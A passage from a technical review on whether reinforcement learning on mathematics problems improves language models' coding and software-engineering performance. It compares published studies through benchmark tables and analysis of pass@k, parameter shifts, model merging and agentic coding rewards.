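Li and colleagues also presented the two tests differently, showing the model three solved examples before each MBPP question and none before a HumanEval question. A model trained to reason at length and then write a short mathematical answer may respond unpredictably to examples in a different style. Li and colleagues used the same template in training and testing, so any formatting problem would have to lie in the answers themselves. They noticed something similar in the reverse experiment, where code training lowered the raw model's mathematics scores. When they read its outputs, they found inconsistent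 formats that kept the scoring program from extracting correct answers.

Whether the starting model was tuned matters less. After training on Countdown, the tuned version lost 2.3 points on average and the raw version lost 37.9, but after training on contest mathematics, the tuned version lost 7.1 and the raw version 6.9. The same raw Qwen2.5 model also nearly doubled its LiveCodeBench score after mathematics training in the SimpleRL results.

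Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also used that raw model. They trained a separate copy for each of six fields, using 3,000 problems per field, and tested every copy on all six. Mathematics, code and science gained readily from training on one another. Logic puzzles, tables and predicting the output of programs improved meaningfully only with training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to models having already been trained on a lot of text about mathematics, code and science, so practice in one field can bring out ability in the others.

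They continued each run until scores levelled off, so that the model had finished learning how to respond. They also checked each run on 13 tasks every ten steps and kept the version with the best average. This favours versions that do well across the tasks and could hide damage that appears later in training. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, which mixed mathematics with puzzles, the HumanEval score rose slightly at first and then fell a long way.

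Narrow training seems to make the damage worse. Countdown, which teaches a single skill, did by far the most harm to the raw model. Adding contest mathematics to it raised the coding average from 29.6% to 64.2%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with logic puzzles. Training on one collection left the average at 56.1% and training on another left it at 68.0%, but training on both raised it to 71.4%, above where the model had started. When they trained on mathematics and code together, the average reached 75.1%, about a point higher than with code alone. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that keeping only problems of suitable difficulty improved results in the field trained on but weakened transfer to others.

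Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on the same two tests, so the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained the raw Qwen3-4B model on 5,000 contest mathematics problems, and its score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval and from 44.1% to 61.1% on MBPP. Their model was newer and smaller, they worded the coding tests as chat requests, and they trained with about 75,000 attempts in total, against roughly 960,000 for a full run on Li and colleagues' settings.

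Yin and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of transfer lack. They trained another copy of the model on ordinary conversation prompts, such as requests for advice or writing. A reward model scored each reply without using a reference answer. This copy reached 82.3% on HumanEval, almost the same as the mathematics-trained copy, and 56.4% on MBPP, about five points lower than the mathematics-trained copy. So nearly all the HumanEval gain, and most of the MBPP gain, came from something common to both kinds of training.

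Yin and colleagues suggest that coding improved because a good reward model already favours sound reasoning, so training on conversation improves reasoning too. Another possibility is that a raw model often answers coding requests badly, and almost any reinforcement learning teaches it to answer properly. Yin and colleagues checked for format errors on MATH500, where correct reasoning with an unreadable answer accounted for 1.8% of the raw model's responses, but not on the coding tests. Training another copy only to imitate chat replies raised its HumanEval score by six points and its MBPP score by nearly eight, but lowered its MATH500 score by 25. This result fits the second explanation, at least for part of the gain.

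Li and colleagues' result most likely arose because heavy training on narrow problems locked the raw model into a style of answering that one coding test couldn't handle. Scoring the same trained models again with several templates, and counting the answers the scoring program failed to read, would test this with little extra work. In the contest-mathematics run, the tuned model's scores fell by 4.9 points on HumanEval and 9.2 on MBPP. That drop is harder to explain by answer style, because the tuned model had already learned to answer requests in the normal way.

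NVIDIA's results are more convincing evidence of transfer than the large gains of raw models, because the distilled models could already lay out a program after a long chain of reasoning and still improved. Their gains were smaller, at 3 to 7 points on LiveCodeBench.

### From mathematics to code, and back again

In Mistral's results, mathematics training appears to help code more than code training helps mathematics when each gain is measured as a share of the gain from direct training. In raw points, code training added more on AIME (17.5) than mathematics training added on LiveCodeBench (15.6). The order changes because direct training improved mathematics much more than code.

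*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger asymmetry in a different skill, choosing the best of several proposed solutions to a problem. The study trained small models on examples that each contained 2 to 16 solutions, some right and some wrong, and rewarded them for picking a right one. One copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics solutions and another on programs. The table gives their accuracy at choosing among eight solutions to each problem, written by a model of the same size. HMMT is a mathematics contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

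| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |

In choosing programs, the selector trained on mathematics gained 1.7 points, or 82% of the 2.1-point gain from training directly on code. That percentage is weak evidence of transfer because the direct gain was so small. On the three mathematics contests, the code-trained selector gained 4.7 points on average, about a third of the mathematics-trained selector's 13.9. When a larger model with 4 billion parameters wrote the solutions, training on mathematics improved program selection slightly more than training on code did (1.4 points versus 0.7).

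Toshniwal and colleagues blame part of the difference on the reward for code. Unit tests can pass a faulty program or reject a correct one, while a math answer is usually plainly right or wrong. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that when they added problems with weak tests to their code training, the model's score on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through, and when they added problems with wrong tests, the score stopped improving early.

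Code training may therefore look less effective than it is. If so, the share of the coding gain that mathematics recovers partly reflects poor code data, and it should fall as test suites improve. NVIDIA's later code stage, which used carefully built tests, raised the smaller model's v5 score by 7.4 points after mathematics had raised it by 6.8.

*ROSS* (2026) offers a weaker hint in the same direction. The method uses supervised learning to train a model on selected parts of the attempts written during an RL run. Training on attempts from a mathematics run improved every coding score measured. Training on attempts from a code run had mixed effects in mathematics, lowering the AIME 2025 score by 1.8 points but raising AIME 2026 by 1.6 and a recent HMMT contest by 2.7. Because the final training step is a form of imitation, these results aren't direct evidence about RL.

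In a few studies, training on mathematics has tended to help coding more than training on code helps mathematics, but there is at least one clear exception. For Li and colleagues' tuned model, code training raised the MATH500 score from 69.0% to 72.0%, while training on contest mathematics lowered the coding average by seven points.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

The largest model in these controlled experiments has 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues trained it on each of their six fields and found a pattern very similar to their 7-billion-parameter model's, but they show the individual results as a colour chart. The largest model with published before-and-after coding scores is Mistral's, which has 24 billion parameters.

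| Study | Size (billion parameters) | Starting model | LiveCodeBench gain from mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +6.8 (v5), +3.5 (v6) |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 | Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | +4.7 (v5), +4.2 (v6) |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +5.5 (v5), +3.0 (v6) |
| Huan and colleagues | 14 | Raw | +10.9 (v2) |
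| *Magistral* | 24 | Mistral's 24B model | +15.6 (v5) |

Model size alone doesn't explain these gains. At 14 billion parameters, the raw model gained about twice as much as the distilled one, although the two groups used different sets of problems. The models that started with the highest coding scores tended to gain the least. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two starting models directly.

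Mistral also trained a larger model, Magistral Medium, whose LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.1% to 59.4%. That run used mathematics and code together, so the contribution of mathematics is unknown. Companies now train new flagship models from ones that have already had extensive practice on code. If the gain from math-only training keeps shrinking as the starting model improves, it may add very little to a flagship model's contest programming. Nobody has published a math-only experiment at that scale.

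## What carries over, and why more under reinforcement learning than under imitation?

Practice on contest mathematics problems usually raises a model's LiveCodeBench score, even though the problems contain no faulty programs or test suites. Researchers explain this in three ways. Training may teach general habits, such as reasoning for longer, checking results and dropping an approach that has failed. It may make a model succeed more often at coding problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. Or RL may do less harm than imitation because it trains on text the model wrote itself. This third explanation can account for why mathematics training doesn't lower a coding score, but not for why it raises one.

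All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations for tasks far from mathematics.

### Habits of working

To look for new habits, Huan and colleagues had their trained copies of Qwen3-14B write answers, then checked how highly the starting model ranked each token the copies chose. On a puzzle about the weights of invented creatures, the RL copy departed from the starting model's preferred choices at only 15 tokens, including "Now", "define" and "add", while the copy trained on long reasoning traces did so at 390, many of them "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Across the RL copy's mathematics answers, the changed words were largely connectives such as "But" and "So".

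In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,024 solutions from a small model. The tokens the model was least certain about were mostly reasoning words, while the most certain ones were mostly facts or the endings of words. They then trained Qwen3-4B on only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each solution and let the probabilities of those tokens change more than usual. The model averaged 66.0% on six mathematics tests, against 61.6% for ordinary GRPO on every token. Training on the other tokens as well, with tight limits on how much their probabilities could change, raised the average to 67.1%. In mathematics, RL therefore seems to teach a model mostly at the points where a solution could go several ways.

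But a model can use the words of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. The copy that had learned to write "Wait" and "Alternatively" so often also had its coding score fall. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found a similar mismatch when they tested five skills separately: calculation, listing every case, following a process step by step, recalling facts and finding a planted error. The RL-trained models kept a fairly even profile. Models trained by imitation often improved sharply at calculation or finding errors but fell below the starting model at listing cases and following a process. Programmers need both skills to trace a loop or handle an unusual input, so their decline could help explain the drop in coding. The study doesn't independently confirm Huan's results, because it used the same kind of models and Huan co-wrote it.

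If habits do carry over, the useful part is probably checking at the right time. Imitation trains a model to pause wherever its teacher paused, whether or not the pause helped. RL strengthens a pause only when it occurs in an attempt that ends in the right answer. A more direct test than counting words would be to count how often a check turns a wrong program into a right one, before and after mathematics training.

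### Ability the model already had

A model that solves a coding problem in 5% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try. Over 128 tries, it has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once. If mathematics training raises its success rate to 40%, its test score jumps, although it has gained no new ability. Researchers look for this effect with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the chance is

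$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by RL beat their starting models when each had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the starting models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve.

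The mathematics results of Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this is still disputed. The researchers report both the average score for one attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, any of 64 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 30.6 | 80.0 | 23.5 | 63.3 |
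| The same after GRPO | 42.1 | 80.0 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.6 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 63.3 |
| The same after GRPO | 43.4 | 83.3 | 35.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.1 | 70.0 | 19.9 | 56.7 |
| The same after GRPO | 59.5 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 73.3 |

The distilled model fits the elicitation account well. Its one-attempt scores rose by 11.5 and 5.1 points, but with 64 attempts it solved no more of the 2024 problems than before and two fewer of the 2025 ones. The Qwen3 models improved on both measures, and Qwen3-4B went from solving 17 of the 30 problems in the 2024 contest to 25. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. The training may have partly restored long reasoning that they could already do with it on, and 64 attempts with it off would not reveal that.

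Wen, Liu and colleagues pointed out another weakness of pass@k in a 2025 reply to Yue's paper. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely the more attempts it gets. On AIME, guessing at random among the thousand possible answers would succeed about 6% of the time in 64 tries, and a model guesses better than chance. Wen and colleagues therefore counted only correct answers reached through sound reasoning, and on that measure the RL-trained models kept their lead.

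NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argues instead that RL does extend the range of problems a model can solve if training lasts long enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report results for its 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started from DeepSeek's distilled model and trained on several kinds of task. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved one fewer AIME problem than its starting model in each year. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, it solved 42.8% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 34.4% for the starting model. The evidence for a wider range is therefore better in coding than in mathematics, although 16 attempts are too few to find the limit of either model.

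An earlier result from NVIDIA is the most relevant to transfer from mathematics to coding. NVIDIA's mathematics-trained models kept their lead on coding problems with up to 128 attempts. This makes a simple version of elicitation less likely but can't rule elicitation out, because 128 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish rare ability from none. A starting model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 12% chance of solving it within 128.

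Liu, Wang and colleagues compared success on each LiveCodeBench problem before and after mathematics training. The problems that gained most were generally those the starting model already solved fairly often, and this starting success rate mattered more than the topic. NVIDIA's researchers had stressed topics such as counting and combinatorics. The two findings may be compatible, because a starting model could also do relatively well on mathematical topics. A fair comparison would examine problems of equal starting difficulty across topics.

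This pattern is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks. Suppose training multiplied the odds of success on every problem by 2.5. A problem with a 2% success rate would rise to about 5%, one at 40% would rise to 62.5%, and one at 90% would rise to about 96%. The same change in odds adds by far the most percentage points to the middle problem. Any general improvement would produce something similar, whether it came from elicitation or from new skill.

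Liu, Wang and colleagues also read the answers that had improved. They found better organization, more care with unusual cases and fewer final answers that contradicted earlier steps, but no knowledge that was missing from the starting model's outputs. The care with unusual cases was clearest in the model trained on code, which suggests that training on mathematics teaches only part of what programming requires.

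Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found signs of the same thing inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained simple classifiers to tell, from the model's internal state, which step of a mathematics solution it had reached. Classifiers trained on the base model mostly worked on the tuned versions with over 90% accuracy, and vice versa, so the structure existed before any reasoning training. Steering the model's internal state when a solution seemed to be going wrong also modestly improved accuracy without further training. But the study's reasoning model was trained by distillation, so the result concerns what training starts with more than what RL adds.

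### Training with random rewards

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, the reward may not need to carry much information. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's MATH500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when the rewards depended on whether the answer was correct. The same training often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

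Qwen2.5-Math already often reasoned through mathematics problems by writing Python without running it, and the researchers traced much of the effect to this behavior. It became more common during training even when the rewards were random. They argued that GRPO's cap on each update tends to strengthen whatever a model already does frequently. For some Qwen models, then, mathematics training may include a good deal of practice in writing code, which would make transfer to coding less surprising.

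Correct rewards still matter, even though random rewards can also raise benchmark scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed that Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH500 questions from their opening words, so some of the gain from random rewards probably came from recalling answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

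A copy of the model trained with random rewards would be a useful control for coding transfer. It would show how much of the coding gain depends on rewarding correct mathematics answers and how much comes from almost any RL run. The nearest existing test is Yin and colleagues' copy trained on ordinary conversation, which made most of the same coding gains when training started from a base model. Such a control would probably reproduce less of the gain in a model that already follows instructions and reasons at length.

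### Less damage to other skills

RL may do less damage than imitation partly because it pushes the model less strongly towards unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 1%. If a written solution contains that token, imitation pushes its score up with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. RL can push the token up only after the model writes it, which happens about once in a hundred attempts. Even if each of those attempts earned the +1.73 advantage from the earlier example, the average push would be 0.01 × 0.99 × 1.73, or about 0.017. Imitation's push is nearly sixty times stronger, before accounting for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

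To look for the resulting damage, Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's next-token probabilities had moved from the starting model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The RL copy's divergence was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the copy that imitated direct answers. On average, the tokens that the RL copy chose were about one place lower in the starting model's ranking, while those that the direct-answer copy chose were more than ten places lower.

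Some published differences look larger than they are. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained with RL differed from the starting model at 14 tokens, and the copy trained on long traces differed at 158. But the second copy wrote more than 3,000 tokens, so it differed at about one token in twenty. A short email with 14 differences could have a similar rate.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy's internal activations had moved from the starting model's. At each layer, they reduced the activations to two main dimensions and calculated the shift in the average position. The table lists these shifts beside each copy's average score on the four non-reasoning tests, where the starting model scored 45.7%.

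| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, direct answers | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

On mathematics and other reasoning, the RL copy moved about half as far as the better SFT copy. On the non-reasoning tests, where imitation lowered scores most, the two moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), but the RL copy scored 53.2% and the SFT copy 21.1%. The direct-answer copy moved three times as far as the long-trace copy and scored higher. So the size of the shift does not reliably predict how much a model's scores fall.

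Other models in the same study make the link look weaker still. Alibaba's own tuned Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, had a non-reasoning shift of 129.8, larger than that of any of the three copies, yet it was better than the raw model at following instructions and spotting invented statements. DAPO-Qwen-32B had a non-reasoning shift of only 1.1, but its IFEval score fell by 24 points after RL. Bai and colleagues similarly concluded that the training objective mattered more than the amount of change, because RL and SFT altered comparable proportions of the models' parameters.

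The comparison of shifts is also confounded by learning rate. Huan and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a fifty-fold difference. Both values are ordinary for their methods, but a larger learning rate would move a model further whatever it was learning. Running SFT at several rates until each copy reached the same mathematics score would separate the effect of imitation from that of large updates. The RL copy did stay close to the original model even though Huan and colleagues had turned off the penalty for drifting.

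Liu, Wang and colleagues varied such a penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's more certain tokens while training it on code. The model scored 26.6% on LiveCodeBench v5 with no penalty on those tokens, 29.4% with a small one and 26.2% with one five times larger. Its text became repetitive without the penalty, and it learned slowly when the penalty was too large. Staying near the starting model helps up to a point, but it doesn't produce the improvement by itself.

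### When reinforcement repairs what imitation broke

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found a case in which RL restored a skill that imitation had destroyed, which should not be possible if RL only did less damage. They trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples, which are specific cases that prove a general claim false. The training claims came from undergraduate theorems with one necessary condition removed, and a small program checked whether each proposed counterexample worked.

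The researchers began with SFT on 1,000 written counterexamples. Every claim in that training was false, and the model learned to treat claims as false. On 347 true theorems, given in the training prompt style, it recognized 27% as true before SFT and none afterwards. The 27% understates the starting model's ability, because it often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. But when the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true, the model after SFT called 70% of them false.

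RL then continued from the damaged model, still without any true theorems in its training. When only a valid counterexample earned a reward, recognition of true theorems rose to 66%, averaged over four runs. When meeting some of a claim's conditions earned partial credit, recognition reached only 33%. The two versions were about equally good at finding counterexamples.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the behavior each reward encouraged. Under the simple reward, giving a wrong counterexample and admitting that it couldn't find one both earned the model zero, so it lost nothing by declining. With partial credit, the model could earn points for trying, so declining lowered its score. Both versions used RL with the same data and starting point, and a penalty kept both close to the damaged model, so small changes to the model can't explain why one recovered so much better.

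Transfer to ordinary mathematics also came mostly during the RL stage. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 83% at the start, 82% after SFT and 88% after RL. It already answered GSM8K questions in a readable form, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the rise. Its MATH500 score rose from 13% to 55% after SFT and 65% after RL, but this is less informative because the low starting score was largely due to the model ignoring the answer format.

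However, SFT took less than five minutes, while RL used 3,506 problems and about nine hours on the same graphics card. Transfer appeared during the RL stage, but without a longer SFT run, the experiment can't rule out that more imitation training would have produced it too. All the transfer tests were mathematical, so the study provides no direct evidence about coding.

### Approach and topic

What carries over from one problem to another may depend more on the method of solution than on the subject. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics, written with the help of language models. Half the problems in each subject called for an invariant, a quantity that stays fixed while other things change. The other half called for double counting, or counting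 the same collection in two ways and comparing the results.

They then trained models on one group of problems and tested them on another. For a probability problem about invariants, for example, they trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems about invariants and another on probability problems about double counting. The copy trained on the same approach as the test problem scored 10.8 points higher on average than the copy trained on the same topic. In a second experiment, which used number theory and geometry, the advantage was 14.3 points. The advantage held in all 40 comparisons across five models, even though the problems on the same topic were worded more like the test problems.

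The results of the second experiment call for some caution because the advantage of a shared approach was much larger for one of the two approaches tested. When the test problems used the pigeonhole principle, by which, for example, any 13 people must include two born in the same month, the advantage ranged from 15 to 36 points. When they used the other approach, counting what is left out, it ranged from about 1 to 10. Pigeonhole problems often end in the same short formula, such as one more than the number of categories, so a model that had learned only the formula would seem to have learned the approach. Pigeonhole examples may also be better training material.

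The study used SFT on mathematics alone, so applying its result to RL and coding means extrapolating twice. If the result carries over, mathematics should help most with programs that are hard because they require finding an argument, such as a counting method or a quantity that a loop keeps fixed. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding that graph problems and text handling depended more on later training with code. The result would also make "mathematics" too broad a label for a training set, because two sets of contest problems with the same topics could transfer quite differently if one relied on a few standard tricks.

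### Expectations for tasks far from mathematics

General habits should help wherever a model can notice its own mistake while working. For example, when a model traces a bug through a program, an unexpected value shows that something has gone wrong. These habits should help less with a question that depends on a medical fact the model never learned, because checking won't supply it.

Elicitation could matter a lot for long tasks made of familiar steps. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without an error in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. But if one step requires something the model can't do at all, greater reliability on the other 49 won't help.

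The explanation that RL does less damage than imitation predicts the least transfer. On tasks far from mathematics, RL would leave scores roughly unchanged, while heavy imitation of mathematics solutions might lower them. Bai and colleagues found that mathematics-trained models transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks, which is consistent with this explanation. But the result would be the same if the models had learned habits that don't help on those tasks.

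The results on approach suggest that mathematics training would help with some parts of a job more than others. In research, it might help with deriving a consequence or finding a flaw in an argument, because contest solutions contain similar steps. Choosing which question to study has no obvious counterpart in a contest, where someone else has chosen the question and guaranteed that it has an answer.

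Researchers can test the elicitation account on a distant task before training by having the starting model attempt it a hundred or more times and asking experts to judge the attempts. If some are good, training can strengthen an ability the model already has. If none are, any later improvement from mathematics training would be evidence of new ability. Running the project's tests can replace most of the expert judging for a bug fix, but experts would have to read every attempt at a research plan.

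## Does the gain reach real software engineering?

Math-only training usually adds a few points on LiveCodeBench, where each problem fits on a page and the answer is one short program. Most working programmers instead spend their time changing existing projects. The direct test would be to score a model on SWE-bench Verified before and after RL on mathematics alone. The closest studies instead mixed mathematics into an agent's training, taught a model to use a tool on mathematics problems, or trained agents on one kind of task and tested them on another.

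### What a project asks of a model

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project as it stood before the fix and a written description of the problem. It has to find the faulty code itself, a search that contest problems don't require. In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent with 8 billion parameters that averaged 175 steps per issue. Before its first edit, it searched the project about 20 times and opened about 10 files.

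An agent also has to recover from errors. When a command fails, or a test breaks in a file the agent never opened, it must decide whether its own change was the cause. A model solving a mathematics problem can reread its working, but it gets no outside feedback.

An issue requesting one change rarely lists the other features that must keep working or the conventions the maintainers follow. SWE-bench checks some of these unstated requirements by running tests of existing behaviour alongside tests of the fix.

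### DeepSeek's early evidence

DeepSeek's first reasoning models were an early sign that gains on contest problems might not extend to real software engineering. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold, while *DeepSeek-R1* describes a modest gain in software engineering. Even that gain came from a training mix that included bug fixing, so mathematics alone probably contributed less. Still, one company's results from one training recipe can't separate the effect of mathematics from that of direct practice.

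### Adding mathematics to an agent's training

Wang and colleagues tried to combine mathematics and coding skills by mixing the training data. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on 30,000 recorded sessions of a coding agent and the other on 30,000 such sessions plus 30,000 mathematics solutions.

The extra mathematics made the agent worse. It resolved 41.1% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified, against 44.0% for the copy trained only on coding sessions. It also thought for longer at each step and took fewer steps. Wang and colleagues repeated the mixed training with two, three, four and five passes through the data, and no version scored above 41.1%, so too little training probably doesn't explain the lower score.

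They also tested a model that DeepSeek made by distilling an updated DeepSeek-R1 into the same Qwen base. It resolved 0.2% of the issues. On average it took nine steps per issue and wrote 1,800 tokens of reasoning at each step, so it hardly interacted with the project. The score is weak evidence about whether the model could fix a bug, because it had not learned to work as an agent.

### Merging the parameters instead

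Wang and colleagues suspected that the two skills clash mainly when a model learns both from the same data. Their method, M2A, combines finished models by arithmetic on their parameters, without further training. It computes a reasoning update by subtracting the shared base model's parameters from the distilled model's. A plain merge adds a fraction of this update to the agent, which can disturb the agent's pattern of alternating between thinking and acting, so M2A first removes the part of the update most likely to do so.

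To find that part, the researchers ran their agent on about 300 other coding tasks and sampled 100 single steps. They recorded the model's internal states within five tokens of each point where it started thinking, stopped thinking or called a tool. These states span a set of protected directions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering those directions, the merge for one layer is

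$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{reason}}\,(I - QQ^\top)$$

Suppose one row of the reasoning update is (2, 3) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The original row adds 2 to the output for an internal state of (1, 0). The term in brackets turns the row into (0, 3), which adds nothing for a state of (1, 0) and still adds 3 for a state of (0, 1). The reasoning update therefore acts only on directions of the internal state that the agent's switching between thought and action does not depend on, at least for the states the researchers sampled.

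The factor α scales each layer's reasoning update to the size of the agent's own update, so the reasoning update can't overwhelm it. M2A also skips layers where the two updates point in less similar directions than average.

| Model | Issues resolved (%) | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 44.0 | 253 | 175 |
| Distilled reasoning model | 0.2 | 1,801 | 9 |
| Trained on agent and mathematics data | 41.1 | 347 | 150 |
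| Plain merge | 47.6 | 837 | 87 |
| M2A | 51.2 | 327 | 178 |

M2A resolved 36 more issues than the agent it started from. M2A searched about 25 times before its first edit, up from 20, and made about 17 edits per issue, down from 20. The plain merge wrote more than twice as much reasoning per step as M2A but resolved fewer issues. When the researchers left out the protected directions, most of M2A's gain disappeared.

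The 7.2-point gain probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The researchers compared settings on SWE-bench Verified itself, which favours the setting that happens to suit those 500 issues, although they tuned most of the rival merging methods the same way. When they ran the merged model in two other agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands) without retuning it, the gains were 3.8 and 3.2 points. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.6% to 23.0%.

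It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from mathematics. Wang and colleagues call the added skill mathematical reasoning, but the distilled model learned from a general reasoning model whose training included code. The mixing experiment and the merge both used models trained by imitation, which often damages skills outside mathematics. RL on mathematics might have damaged the agent's other skills less. Merging in a copy trained by RL on mathematics alone, such as the one Huan and colleagues made from Qwen3-14B, would be a much better test of transfer.

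### Tool use learned on mathematics

An agent needs to know when to run a program and what to do with the output, and a model can practise both on mathematics. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a Python interpreter and trained them by RL on mathematics problems only. This group is based mainly at the Chinese company Meituan and is separate from the NVIDIA group. A model could write a short program, read the result and continue reasoning, up to five times per problem at first and ten times later.

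The reward had two parts. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A properly formed tool call earned another point, a small formatting error earned nothing and an unusable call lost a point.

The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, TheoremQA (whose questions require applying known theorems) and held-out questions from WebInstruct, a collection that includes business, biology and philosophy. The table gives the average of the three scores.

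| Model | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's tuned model, no tool | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Alibaba's tuned model, with the interpreter | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| After RL on mathematics with the interpreter | 53.2 | 62.0 |

Giving the models the interpreter without practice lowered both scores by five or six points, so using it well is a separate skill. After practice on mathematics, the models benefited from it in other subjects.

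The size of the gain is harder to trust. The trained models started from raw versions but were compared with Alibaba's tuned ones, so the table doesn't show how much the training improved them. The tuned 32-billion-parameter model also scored only 43.1% on MATH500, below the 51.9% of the tuned 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model in the same family should not be worse at contest mathematics, and the most likely cause is unreadable answers.

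Much of the benefit also seems to depend on learning the form of a tool call. When Chen and colleagues removed the two-part reward, their smaller model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the tuned model without tools (60.4%) and well below the full method (73.6%). Agents need to call tools correctly, so this skill is useful to carry over. But the trained model averaged about four exchanges with the interpreter per problem, on questions that stated everything it needed, which is very different from taking 175 steps inside an unfamiliar project.

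### From one coding task to another

If RL on mathematics helps with software projects, RL on software projects should at least help with other software projects. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested this at a much larger scale in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, whose experts wrote the training tasks, so the company has an interest in the result. They used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent changed a real project, and in the other 700 it produced a specific output in a command-line environment.

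Their reward differs from the all-or-nothing kind common in mathematics. It is the fraction of the requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks any existing behaviour covered by a test:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{every test of existing behaviour passes}] \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{requested checks}}$$

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requests gets a reward of 0.25, but one that breaks even one of 100 existing tests gets zero, even if it meets all 12 requests. Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that fully solves a task one time in ten learns nothing from that task in about 43% of training steps, because all eight of its attempts fail.

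Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Issues that need changes to several files | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | New features for existing projects | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
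| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take hours to build | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

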